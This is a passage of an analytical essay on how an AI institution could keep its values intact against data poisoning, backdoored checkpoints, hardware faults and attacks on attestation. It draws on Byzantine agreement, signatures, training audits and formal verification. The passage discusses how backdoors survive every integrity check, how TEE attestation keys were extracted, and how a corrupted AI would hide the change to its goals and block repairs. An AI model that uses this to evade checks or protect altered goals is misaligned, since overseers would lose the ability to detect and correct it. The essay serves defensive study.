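All of these errors are accidental, but an attacker could deliberately create more by poisoning material that every developer uses. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that companies train on overlapping public data, so poison in that data can reach every model in a mixed group. Using models from five companies therefore doesn't give five independent chances to avoid the poison.

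### Traitors among the voters

A vote also requires the honest AIs to agree on how everyone voted. A corrupted AI might tell one honest AI "approve" and another "reject", and the two could then count different results. Lamport, Shostak and Pease studied this in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). In their version, generals camped around an enemy city have to agree by messenger on whether to attack, and some of the generals are traitors.

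Suppose a commander sends orders to two lieutenants, Anna and Ben, and one of the three is a traitor. Anna receives the order "attack", but Ben tells her that his order was "retreat". Either Ben is lying or the commander sent them different orders, and Anna cannot tell which. She has to attack, because the commander may be loyal. For the same reason, Ben has to retreat if that is the order he received. A treacherous commander can therefore send one of them into battle alone.

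Adding a third lieutenant solves the problem. Each lieutenant tells the other two what order they received, and all three follow the majority of the three orders. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two correct orders out of three. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and have the same three orders, so they reach the same decision.

Lamport and colleagues proved that in general it takes at least 3*f* + 1 participants to withstand *f* traitors when messages are unsigned. A group needs four members to withstand one traitor and 31 to withstand ten. If participants can sign their messages with signatures that nobody can forge, a traitor can no longer misreport what somebody else said, and the loyal participants can agree on each order no matter how many traitors there are.

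But a group can agree on a bad decision. If it decides by majority, traitors who hold most of the votes control the outcome, with or without signatures. The theorem shows what a large enough honest group can do, but not how to keep it honest. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that the standard theory assumes a fixed, known number of traitors, whereas an attack through a supplier can keep adding more.

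If 31 AIs run the same weights, a single backdoor can turn all 31 into traitors at once. To withstand the corruption of one whole design, an institution would need at least four designs with equal votes. With three, the corrupted design would hold a third of the votes, and the theorem holds only if traitors have less than a third.

Today's models are also bad at carrying out such agreements themselves. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), a single disruptive agent was enough to stop groups of small Qwen models from agreeing. Anand and Pappas found in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) that language models could fail to agree even where the theory guarantees that a suitable algorithm exists. Adding filters from the classical theory improved the results. An institution would probably do better to let ordinary software run the agreement procedure, though it would then have to protect that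 software too.

### Identical copies or different designs

A large advantage of identical copies is that they should give identical answers. If they receive the same input and perform the same calculations in the same order, any difference between their answers reveals a fault, which the owner can investigate straight away.

AIs with different designs share fewer flaws, but they may disagree even when all of them are honest. Two AIs trained in different ways might both be loyal to a constitution and still disagree about whether it bans a new kind of device. Lamport and colleagues note that majority voting assumes all the working processors produce the same output from the same input. When that assumption fails, disagreement is no longer a reliable sign of corruption, and a few corrupted AIs can decide the outcome.

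For example, suppose seven designs vote and an attacker has corrupted two of them. If the five honest ones agree, they win five to two. If they split three to two, the attacker can make either side win. Lamport and colleagues think this does little harm, because neither option can be called bad when loyal generals are almost evenly divided. That is reasonable for a single battle, but over thousands of years an attacker could tip every close case in the same direction. Each decision would be defensible, but together they could change what the constitution means in practice.

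The institution could reduce honest disagreement between designs by training them all on the same detailed explanation of its values, but any error or poison in that explanation would then affect every design. Ron and colleagues saw this on a small scale when an ambiguous rule about angles in the shared specification led to repeated failures.

Another option is to require unanimity for the most dangerous decisions. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if they disagreed. If four designs each independently approve a bad update 1% of the time, the chance that all four approve it is one in 100 million. But if each also independently rejects a good update 1% of the time, together they will block about 4% of good updates. A single corrupted design could block every update, including the one meant to repair it. Requiring unanimity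 therefore makes it harder to get a bad update approved but easier to block good ones, which may be acceptable for an institution that can wait.

Identical copies and different designs are useful against different faults, so an institution would probably want both. It could run several identical copies of each design to catch hardware errors, and have the designs vote to catch flaws in any one design.

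### If the values were a separate file

Redundancy would protect an AI's values better if they were separate from the rest of its mind. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider an AI whose goals are an explicit formula that learning never changes. Finnveden points out that such goals would be straightforward to preserve, because the AI's owner could store the file of values in many places and protect it with error correction.

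Today's neural networks have no such file. Their values, as far as they have any, are spread across the same weights as their knowledge and skills. A written constitution can be a separate file, but the weights determine how the AI interprets it.

Even an explicit formula might not be enough. An AI with a formula for preventing the use of banned weapons still has to work out what counts as a weapon. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman warn that goals depend on other concepts, and that nobody knows what would happen to a goal if those concepts changed meaning. An attacker could change the AI's concept of a weapon while leaving every copy of the file intact.

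However many copies there are, error correction can only ensure that a computer stores data and runs its program correctly, and an AI's values might change as a result of running that program correctly. Suppose five copies of an AI train on the same poisoned data. Each calculates its new weights without error, and all five results match. The copies vote unanimously for the new weights, and error correction then preserves whatever values the poisoned data produced.

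Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest a partial solution. If the drift is random, an institution can give many AIs slightly different experiences and take a majority vote, so that their changes cancel out. For an important decision, it can also start several fresh copies of the original AI, tell each one only what it needs to know, and explain the situation differently to each before they discuss it. These copies will not have drifted, but false records could still mislead all of them.

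## Can integrity checks prove that nothing has been changed?

Voting and error correction protect whatever the owner stored, so the owner also needs a way to tell the right checkpoint from a substitute. An integrity check tests whether data, software or hardware is what it is supposed to be. Good checks can show that a running model came from exactly the file that somebody approved, but not that the file deserved approval. Every chain of checks also ends at a component that nothing else checks.

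### Hashes and signatures

An owner could compare a checkpoint bit by bit with a second copy, but would need a copy that nobody had altered. A hash function makes this easier by calculating a short value, called a hash, from a file of any size. SHA-256, one of the most widely used hash functions, always produces 256 bits. Changing a single bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash, so the owner only has to keep the original hash safe and compare it with one recalculated from the file.

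An ordinary checksum catches most accidental changes, but an attacker can get around it. If a file contains the numbers 3 and 5 and the owner records their sum, 8, an attacker can change the numbers to 4 and 4 without changing the sum. A good hash function makes it impractical to find a substitute like this, although substitutes must exist because there are more possible files than hashes. To find any two files with the same SHA-256 hash by trial and error, an attacker would have to hash about 2^128 files. (*N* files form about *N*²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with a probability of 1 in 2^256.) At a billion billion files a second, this would take about 10 trillion years. Nobody has proved that there is no faster method, but cryptographers trust SHA-256 because many people have looked for one and failed.

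An attacker who can replace a file may also be able to replace the stored hash. A digital signature prevents this. The signer makes it with a secret private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. In RSA, an old and still common method, the public key includes a number *n* that is the product of two large primes. To sign a hash *h*, the signer raises it to a private power *d* and keeps the remainder after dividing by *n*:

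*s* = *h*ᵈ mod *n*

Anyone can then raise *s* to a public power *e* and check that the remainder is *h*. With toy values of *n* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7, the signature on the hash 4 is 4⁷ mod 33 = 16, and the check gives 16³ mod 33 = 4. An attacker who works out that 33 is 3 × 11 can calculate *d* and sign anything. Real keys use numbers with hundreds of digits, which are far harder to factor.

A model usually comes as several files, including its weights, settings and vocabulary. The signature format published by OpenSSF (2025), an industry group for open-source security, lists the hash of every file and puts one signature on the whole list, so an attacker can't mix genuine files from different versions. NVIDIA signs models in this format just before publishing them in its catalogue. Google (2025) wants developers to sign models at every stage from training to use, because people can't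 find tampering by looking at the weights.

### From the end of training to a running chip

Suppose an institution has finished training a new value-enforcing AI. A computer hashes the final checkpoint, and several officers sign the hash. Banerjee and Aarne recommend requiring more than one party to authorise a deployment, so that a corrupt insider can't approve a model alone. The signatures prove that someone with the officers' keys signed that hash. They show that the officers approved the file they meant to approve only if nobody stole the keys and the computer hashed the right file. A corrupted computer could show the officers the test results of one checkpoint and the hash of another.

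The institution then sends the checkpoint to a distant server, which recalculates the hash and checks the signatures. A match proves that the file did not change on the way, even if it passed through untrusted disks and networks. But this assumes that nobody has tampered with the checking program, and an attacker could have replaced it with one that approves every file.

Secure boot protects the checking program. When the server starts, a small program stored permanently in the chip checks the signature on the next program before running it. That program checks the one after it, and so on up to the software that loads the model. Each check proves that the manufacturer or owner signed the next program, but only if the program doing the checking works correctly, and the signed software may still have bugs.

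The institution's headquarters can't see any of this from far away, so it uses remote attestation, in which the chip sends a signed report on the software it started. The chip keeps a running value, *r*, that programs cannot set directly. Before each program starts, the chip updates it:

*r′* = hash(*r*, program)

The final value depends on every program and the order in which they ran, so malicious software that ran early cannot erase its trace later. The chip signs this value together with a random number that headquarters has just sent, which proves that the report is new. Headquarters then compares the value with the one it expected.

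Headquarters still needs a reason to believe that a genuine chip signed the report. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that the signing key comes from a secret inside the chip, and that the manufacturer issues a certificate for the key. The chain of integrity checks ends at the secret and the circuits that use it. These are the root of trust, the part that the checks assume is trustworthy but do not verify.

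That assumption may not hold. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) points out that an untrustworthy manufacturer can compromise the root of trust. A malicious chip that replaces weights internally, like the one in *Evil from Within*, could pass every check above. Nvidia's GPUs can run programs in a protected mode, but *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes the system behind it as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

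### Attacks on the root of trust

Attestation is often used with a trusted execution environment (TEE), which isolates and usually encrypts a program's memory so that even the computer's operator can't read it. In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat this protection cheaply.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe one such attack. For less than $1,000, they built equipment to observe the encrypted data passing between a server's processor and its memory. The processor always encrypted the same data at the same address in the same way, so the team could recognise repeated values and use them to work out secret keys. They extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine whose status was "fully trusted" and up to date. With that key, they could sign a false report for any computer. They also passed Nvidia's attestation while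 running programs with no TEE protection at all.

*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) reports that the attacker also has to take control of the server's operating system, but that the attack itself takes about three minutes. Intel and AMD consider physical attacks outside the scope of their TEEs. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not change the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. An earlier Intel design for home computers resisted this kind of attack by varying the encryption each time it wrote data, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. Sakurai concludes that waiting for a hardware fix is unrealistic.

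Sakurai proposes a stopgap in which the organisation that guards a machine signs the chip's unique identification number. A verifier can then check that a report came from a chip in a guarded building rather than one on an attacker's workbench. The check adds about five milliseconds. It doesn't protect against attackers who can reach the guarded machines, whom Sakurai explicitly leaves out of scope. In an institution staffed by AIs, those attackers would be the AIs that maintain the hardware.

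Guards do not stop attacks made through software either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract the root secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan server processors derive the keys that sign their reports. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk records that Google found an earlier flaw in February 2025. AMD was using an insecure hash in the signature check for its microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor, so an attacker could get the processor to accept malicious microcode.

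After a leak like this, a forged report looks exactly like a real one, so getting more reports from the same chip would not help. The institution would have to stop trusting that kind of chip and check its AIs on another kind, which it could do only if it had kept both kinds.

### Changes after the check

Even if the root of trust is sound, a check at startup only proves that the weights were correct at startup. A Rowhammer attack could flip a bit in memory a minute later. Banerjee and Aarne recommend regularly comparing the model in use with its reference hash, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel. An attacker could still act between two comparisons; one remote attack needed only 32 seconds to flip a bit. Comparing weights would also miss changes to the code that uses them or to the data in the KV cache.

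Rerunning some of the AI's answers on a separate machine would cover all of these. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that repeated runs of the same models on the same inputs gave outputs identical to the last bit, as long as the type of chip, software, number format and division of work between chips stayed the same. An auditor who recreates those conditions can therefore treat any difference as a sign of a fault or an attack. A changed weight usually alters the last digits of a calculation even when the AI chooses the same words, so the auditor may be able to detect the change without finding a backdoor's trigger.

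Until recently, this kind of check slowed servers down considerably. A server handles many requests at once, and the number of requests can affect the rounding in each answer. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab removed this effect in 2025, but the first version of its fix reduced the server's throughput by about 61.5%. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a leading Chinese model, describes software that removes the effect with minimal overhead.

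If an attacker changed the weights for a single answer and then restored them, auditors who reran 1% of the answers would have a 99% chance of missing the change. Rerunning answers also can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the approved checkpoint, because the auditors' copy would have the same backdoor and give the same answer.

### Signing a poisoned checkpoint

If 250 poisoned documents plant a backdoor during training, the backdoor is in the weights before anyone calculates the first hash. Every check then passes, because the officers sign the corrupted file, the server confirms that it is the file they signed, and the chip correctly reports that it is running the approved software. Secure boot would also block a repair until someone signed the clean checkpoint.

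Schneier on Security's *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity* uses "integrity" in a broader sense that would cover this case. It requires data to be accurate and complete when collected, as well as unchanged afterwards. A hash only helps detect later changes.

Owners therefore have to check the training run as well, but a single reference hash isn't enough for this. Training changes the weights at every step, so, as Banerjee and Aarne note, there is no stable version to compare them with.

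### Records of the training data

Developers can keep a record of the data that nobody can secretly change. Banerjee and Aarne suggest storing data so that it can be written only once, requiring several people to approve any change, and logging every filter the developer applies. For text written by an AI, the record should name the model that wrote it, so that developers can watch for traits passing from one model to the next. They also suggest occasionally adding known poison to the data. If the filters miss it, somebody may have tampered with them.

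Hashes can protect the order and contents of such a record. Each new entry gets a hash that also depends on the previous one:

*h*ᵢ = hash(*h*ᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

Changing an old entry in a hash-chained training record changes every later hash, so anyone who kept the latest hash can detect the change. But an intact record could still leave out data that the trainer secretly used.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term "proof of training data" for any procedure that lets a trainer convince an outsider that particular data produced particular weights. One of the paper's tests relies on models briefly doing unusually well on examples they have just seen. If a checkpoint shows no such improvement on the data the trainer says it was just trained on, the trainer's account is probably false.

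This test is good at detecting data that the trainer falsely claims to have used, but not at detecting a small amount of data that the trainer used but didn't report. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that Choi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and that an attacker needs only a small addition to create a backdoor.

### Repeating the training

The most thorough check is to repeat the training and see whether it produces the same weights. It usually won't, because different chips add numbers in different orders and round them differently. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes deterministic calculations, which give the same result every time on the same machine, from reproducible ones, which give the same result on any machine, down to the last bit. Outside auditors need reproducibility if they have different hardware.

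Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn, a company that builds systems for sharing AI training between computers, trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights in a fully reproducible way. Their software makes every device add numbers in a fixed order and round them at the same points. It treats extremely small numbers as zero, because Apple's chips already do. It calculates each random number from a starting value and a position in the sequence, so every device gets the same ones. The training data comes in the same order however many machines are working.

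The company published the data, the code, a hash for every training step and a checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone with an ordinary computer can repeat one step of a run that used 48 data-centre GPUs and compare the results. Repeating the whole run on one computer would take far too long, so the plan is for many independent auditors to check different steps. If every step passed, that would prove that the declared data and procedure produced the final weights.

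This would be particularly useful against tampered hardware. The software runs on chips from several manufacturers, so if a malicious circuit altered the training on one kind of chip, the resulting hash would differ from the one produced by another company's untampered chips. However, Gensyn's library of mathematical operations is proprietary, and a flaw in it could affect every auditor who uses it.

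Reproducible training on the full set of machines took about five times as long as well-optimised ordinary training. At that rate, a three-month run would take more than a year. Gensyn could train on only about a tenth as much data as the developers of a comparable model, and its model did worse on standard tests. DeepSeek's deterministic training has little overhead, but DeepSeek describes it as a way to find bugs and study instability. An outsider auditing a DeepSeek run would still need the data, the saved states and suitable hardware.

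### Checking a few steps at random

An auditor can save most of the work by repeating only some of the steps. If the auditor checks each step with probability *q* and the attacker tampered with *k* steps, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

For an auditor who checks 1% of the steps, this gives:

| Steps the attacker tampered with | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
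| 250 | 92% |
| 500 | 99.3% |

An attacker would rather tamper with few steps, because random checks are then less likely to detect the tampering. But in experiments by Souly and colleagues, poison seemed to work better when it was spread over many steps. Packing it into ten steps would lower the chance of detection to about 10% but probably require more poisoned documents. If random checks were the only defense, an attacker who could replace all the weights in one step would face even less risk of detection.

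*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines random checks with compact fingerprints of the weights taken before and after every step. The fingerprint after one step must match the fingerprint before the next, so an attacker can't simply swap the weights in between. Repeating 1% of the steps lengthened training by at most 19% for a model with 2 billion weights. The system caught nearly every attack that added, removed or replaced enough data to matter, but the tests spread the tampering evenly over the run, which makes it easiest to catch.

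The system also has a root of trust, a program on the trainer's computer that chooses the steps and signs the records. Liu and Sharma deliberately made the program hard to understand, but they describe the claim that the trainer can't alter or imitate it as an engineering assumption.

The auditor must choose which training steps to check after the trainer has committed to the records. Otherwise the trainer could behave honestly on just those steps. *ReplayAudit* (2026) applies this rule for companies that pay somebody else to fine-tune a model. In a test with a model of 7 billion weights, the trainer sealed the records, and the auditor then drew ten steps at random. The first seven passed and the eighth failed, so the auditor rejected the run.

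Auditing a training run also requires a lot of storage. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes, so saving the weights after each of 100,000 training steps would take 200,000 terabytes. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes dividing the steps and the model's layers into blocks, saving only what passes between blocks, and recalculating the rest during an audit.

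### Proofs that need no replay

Cryptography can be used to verify training without repeating it. A zero-knowledge proof lets a trainer prove that they performed a calculation correctly without revealing its private data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that every update in a training run can be proved this way, and that the proofs can be combined into a single certificate. The verifier would not have to trust the trainer's chips, because a chip that calculated incorrectly could not produce a valid proof.

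The main obstacle is the computation required. According to Liu and Sharma, one of these systems takes a little under a second per update for a model with 10 million weights, less than 1% the size of Gensyn's. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) says training is much harder to prove than a single answer because it is long, often involves randomness, and builds each step on the one before.

None of these methods finds poison in the declared data. An auditor would know which documents the model was trained on but, as *Phantom Transfer* showed, not necessarily what it learned from them. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that a full audit doesn't remove a model's biases, but they go too far in claiming that it lets an auditor be certain which biases may be present. The records would be more useful after somebody discovered a backdoor, because investigators could search them for its source and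 retrain from a checkpoint that predates the poison.

### How well companies protect their models

In Forethought's note on data poisoning, Davidson sorts the protection of AI models into three levels:

| Level | Prevents model swaps | Audits the finished model | Keeps tamper-proof records of all training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plan B | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plan C | Not reliably | Yes | No |

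In January 2026, Davidson suspected that the leading AI companies were at Plan C. At that level, an attacker's easiest option is probably a model swap, so better methods for finding poisoned data would not help. Davidson thought that companies would more likely than not reach Plan A before data poisoning could cause a catastrophe, because AI would speed up the engineering. But if superhuman AI came within a few years, companies might have time only for Plan B.

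All three levels include audits of the finished model, but the audits may be the weakest part. NDTV (2026) quotes a February 2026 report in which Anthropic expected narrow backdoors planted by deliberate data poisoning "to be especially difficult to catch".

Companies have since made some of the other protections easier to adopt. DeepSeek's deterministic training would simplify an audit, and Gensyn has shown that a complete public record is possible for a small model. Nvidia's signatures protect customers who download a model from its catalogue, but they can't reveal whether the model was swapped before Nvidia signed it. No leading company has publicly shown that it meets all three conditions of Plan A for its best models. Some may do more in private, since publishing the details would also help attackers.

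### How long the cryptography lasts

All these checks depend on hashes and signatures that nobody can forge, and past methods have lasted decades, not millennia. MD5 and SHA-1 were once the standard hash functions for signatures:

| Hash function | Published | First collision | First practical forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 | 1992 | 2004 | 2008 |
| SHA-1 | 1995 | 2017 | 2020 |

A collision is a pair of different files with the same hash. In 2008 researchers used MD5 collisions to create a certificate that would have let them impersonate almost any secure website. In 2020 others used SHA-1 collisions to forge a certificate of identity in PGP, a system for protecting email. These attacks came 16 years after MD5 was published and 25 years after SHA-1 was. SHA-256 dates from 2001, and nobody has publicly broken it.

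To use a collision, an attacker has to prepare both files in advance, get the owner to sign the harmless one, and later substitute the other. They can't replace just any existing file, so an old checkpoint that honest people made and signed is safer than a new one that an attacker helped to make. An insider could try many variations when creating the pair, because changing the last digits of most weights barely affects a model.

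Signature methods can also weaken gradually. Faster computers and better factoring methods have forced RSA users to adopt longer keys. The US standards agency, NIST, gave government users until the end of 2013 to stop signing with 1024-bit keys, in which *n* has about 309 digits.

A powerful quantum computer would break even larger RSA keys, so governments and companies are moving to methods designed to resist one. Many of these methods, including the signature standard ML-DSA, rely on lattice problems being hard to solve. An attacker who could solve those problems fast enough could forge ML-DSA signatures.

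An attacker may find a weakness and keep it secret, so an institution that waits for a published break before changing its methods could be years behind the attacker.

### Signatures that depend only on hashes

An institution can reduce this risk by using signatures with fewer assumptions. Leslie Lamport, who later worked on the Byzantine generals problem, devised one in the 1970s that needs only a hash function. Suppose the message is two bits long. The signer picks four random secrets and publishes their hashes:

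| | To sign a 0 | To sign a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First bit | *a*₀ | *a*₁ |
| Second bit | *b*₀ | *b*₁ |

To sign the message 10, the signer reveals *a*₁ and *b*₀. Anyone can hash these and compare the results with the published hashes. To sign 11, an attacker would need *b*₁, which the signer has not revealed. Signing a 256-bit hash works the same way with 512 secrets.

The signer can use each set of secrets only once. If they also signed 01, all four secrets would be public, and anyone could sign 00 or 11. Modern versions solve this by combining a huge number of one-time keys into a single public key. NIST adopted one of them, SLH-DSA, as a standard in 2024. Its signatures are about 8 to 50 kilobytes, which is inconvenient for a website but trivial for a checkpoint of several terabytes. SLH-DSA doesn't depend on the difficulty of factoring or lattice problems, so an advance on either wouldn't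 break it, though a serious break in its hash function would.

### Renewing signatures in time

No one can promise that any hash function will last for a million years, so the institution would have to renew its signatures. While it still trusts the old method, it checks the old signature, *s*₁, and then makes a new one with a newer method:

*s*₂ = new signature on newhash(checkpoint, *s*₁, date)

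The new signature proves that *s*₁ was attached to this checkpoint on that date, when nobody could yet forge it. The institution must rehash the checkpoint itself, because if it signed only the old hash, an attacker who had prepared a collision could still substitute the colliding file.

Renewal fails if it comes too late. Suppose an attacker learns to forge the old signatures in year 30 and the institution renews them in year 40. During those ten years, the attacker can put a corrupted checkpoint in the archive with a signature that looks genuine. The institution then cannot tell from the signatures which checkpoint is the original. If it picks the wrong one, its new signature will protect the corrupted version. Signing every checkpoint with two unrelated methods would help, since the attacker would have to break both before the institution replaced either.

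If a method lasts 25 years, the institution would need 40,000 renewals in a million years. If each renewal had a 0.001% risk of failure, the chance that all of them would succeed is about 67%. The institution would also have to replace its chips, because the keys and programs that start secure boot are permanent parts of the hardware. Each new generation of chips would have a new root of trust that somebody could corrupt.

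The institution could instead keep copies of the original checkpoint in several guarded vaults and compare them bit by bit, which requires no cryptography. It would then have to trust the guards, which would probably be AIs running from the same checkpoint.

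## Does a large lead in intelligence close these routes?

A very intelligent AI could search its own machinery for weaknesses, replace the unsafe parts and watch everyone with access, so it would not have to rely on guards and checks that humans designed. This is a better argument that its values would last than the claim that a smart AI is hard to fool. But a lead in intelligence helps mainly against outsiders, and if an attacker does corrupt the AI, the lead then helps the attacker.

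### Why an AI would guard its goals

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any AI with goals would try to stop others from changing them. He imagined an AI that loves books. If an arsonist altered it to enjoy burning them, it would destroy its own collection. The AI can foresee this outcome, which is terrible by its present goals, so it has a reason to prevent the alteration. Omohundro expected such an AI to harden its hardware, keep copies of its goals in several places, and use error correction and hashing to detect changes.

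Nick Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity in *Superintelligence* (2014). He treats it as an instrumental aim, useful for achieving almost any other goal. He allows for exceptions, such as when an AI might change its goals to become a more trustworthy partner, though an institution with no rivals would seldom need to.

By this argument, an AI has a motive to protect itself, but it may lack the ability. The motive also applies only to changes that the AI recognises as changes to its goals. An update that slightly shifts the AI's concept of a weapon might look to it like ordinary learning.

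### Finding the flaws first

AI is already good at finding flaws in software, and better models find more of them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test in which models were given only the unpatched source code of widely used programs containing 21 known bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rediscovered one bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found five, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some newer models recognised some of the bugs from training, but the trend was similar for the nine bugs that no model recognised. Sonnet 4.5 found none of those, Opus 4.5 found one, and Mythos 5.2 found five.

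Anthropic's researchers also found new bugs, including one in Caliptra, an open design for the root of trust in data-centre chips. A flaw in its update process could have let the chip run unverified firmware. A chain of integrity checks depends on a root of trust that it cannot verify, but an intelligent reader can still examine the root's design, which in this case led to a fix.

Attackers can use the same skill. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 try to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. The newer Claude Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Defenders also benefited. Anthropic reports that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.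 Anthropic expects AI to favor defenders eventually, though it may favor attackers in the short term.

A value-enforcing AI would have advantages that Mozilla lacks. It could search its software for years before using it, and it could forbid anyone else from running a model as capable as itself. Whether that is enough depends on how often attacker and defender find the same flaws. Suppose a system has 1,000 flaws and the defender fixes 990 of them. If an attacker has an independent 10% chance of finding each of the remaining ten, it has a 65% chance of finding at least one. If the attacker is a weaker version of the defender and finds only the easier flaws, the defender has already fixed everything the attacker could find. A large lead in intelligence probably brings the situation closer to the second case, but a weaker searcher can still get lucky or look somewhere the stronger one did not.

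### Proving that software is correct

A proof can do better than a search because it can show that a program has no flaws of a particular kind. For example, a program might store data in ten slots and track its position with an 8-bit counter. If the counter is at 0 and the program subtracts 1, the counter wraps around to 255, and the program writes to memory that belongs to something else. A tester finds this flaw only by trying an input that triggers it. A proof of safety must show that no input can bring the counter outside the range 0 to 9.

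Proofs like this used to take experts years. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took about 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, used Claude to do such work for 123 open-source libraries (code that other programs reuse). The libraries came from a Google project that tests open-source software with automatically generated inputs. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

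Claude turned the existing tests into mathematical statements and proved that the programs could not crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A typical proof ran to about 600,000 lines, according to *Приховані помилки у ПЗ*, a report by the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна. Nobody had to read the proofs, because a separate program called Rocq checked every step. Where Claude found a bug, it could fix the code and prove the new version safe. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of almost 64 megabytes, which ordinary testing would be unlikely to try.

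This is some of the best evidence for the optimistic side. The proofs cover the compiled machine code as well as the source, so a malicious compiler could not have added a memory error without being detected. And because Rocq checks the proofs, an institution could accept proofs from an AI it did not trust.

### What the proofs leave out

A proof covers only the property somebody chose to prove. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) argues that people should name the properties proven instead of calling software "formally verified". A program could be correctly proven free of memory errors and still approve every update, including malicious ones.

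The important properties of a value-enforcing AI are hard to state. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that somebody has to specify how an application should behave before an AI can prove that it does. An institution could specify that its software loads only signed checkpoints and multiplies matrices correctly, but software verified to do both would still run a backdoored model as the attacker intended. Nobody knows how to write a mathematical definition of "upholds the constitution" that could be proved about a trillion weights.

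The checker could also be wrong. Anthropic's researchers found more than 100 bugs in a part of Linux that checks whether other programs are safe to run. Proof checkers are much smaller and simpler, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean, a popular one, has had bugs too. Programmers have written Lean's core checker in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. With several independent checkers, such bugs are probably the smallest gap in the proofs.

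A larger one is that the proofs are about a model of the hardware. Anthropic's cover programs that do one thing at a time on a type of chip called RISC-V, in a simplified version of Linux. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a proof for x86, the far more common design used in most servers, so the restriction to RISC-V is starting to ease. But any such model includes rules like this one:

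read(*a*) = the value last written to *a*

Rowhammer breaks the rule that memory keeps a value until an instruction overwrites it. A program can write a 0 to an address and later read back a 1, although no instruction wrote to that address in between. If a 1 there meant that an update's signature was valid, the program would accept a forged update, even though the proof that it never does so contains no logical mistake.

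A smarter AI could make more cautious assumptions about hardware faults, for instance that any two bits in a block may flip, and prove its software safe under them. That would help until an attacker flipped three, as GPUThor did against the error correction that Nvidia had recommended. The AI could also demand evidence that each calculation was correct instead of assuming that the chip works. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), FlashProve can prove which model produced a reply, but at about 72 times the normal cost per GPU.

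An AI far ahead of human engineers might well be able to design memory chips that Rowhammer cannot affect. But the design would rely on the AI's understanding of physics, and if the AI had missed an effect, it would find out only through testing or an attack.

### Who the AI is ahead of

A value-enforcing AI might have a large lead in intelligence over every human but not over the other AIs in its institution. If a hardware fault or poisoned update corrupted one of them, the institution would have an insider as intelligent as its guards and familiar with all their methods.

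Once somebody has changed an AI's values, its intelligence also stops protecting the original ones. Omohundro's AI protects whatever goals it has now. The altered version of his book-lover would have just as good a reason to protect its love of burning books, and would use the same hardened hardware and backup copies. Asking it whether anything had gone wrong would be circular, because it would judge by its altered values. The smarter the AI, the better it would be at hiding the change and blocking repairs.

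So the lead has to prevent the first serious corruption, or leave enough sound AIs to reverse it. An attack usually takes several steps, and the defender may need to notice only one of them. The common claim that attackers have the advantage because they need to succeed only once, while defenders have to succeed every time, is therefore too simple. If an attack has five steps and each has an independent 50% chance of going unnoticed, the chance that all five go unnoticed is about 3%.

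An attacker who could try 100 times without consequences would still have a 96% chance of getting through at least once. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect failed attempts to have serious consequences, because the institution would catch the people involved and learn from every mistake it noticed. This argument is reasonable for human rebels, but weaker for an attacker who can practice on a stolen copy of the system or leave poisoned documents for the AI to find without going near it.

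Watching the humans would at least be cheap. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that renting computing power comparable to a human brain's cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, running one watcher around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year. If computing became ten times cheaper every decade, which is within the historical range they cite, the cost would fall to about $9 a year after 40 years. Watching AIs is harder. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman warn that an AI may not understand what a more capable one is doing, so the institution might have to ban any AI more capable than its own.

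Cybersecurity remains the main uncertainty. An AI that is smarter than its attacker is less likely to be hacked, but its intelligence doesn't limit the damage from a successful hack if all its copies run the same software.

### What a dominant AI could shut off

Some attacks need access that a dominant institution could refuse to give. Others use channels that it needs for its own work:

| Point of attack | What the attacker needs | Could the institution deny it? |
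|---|---|---|
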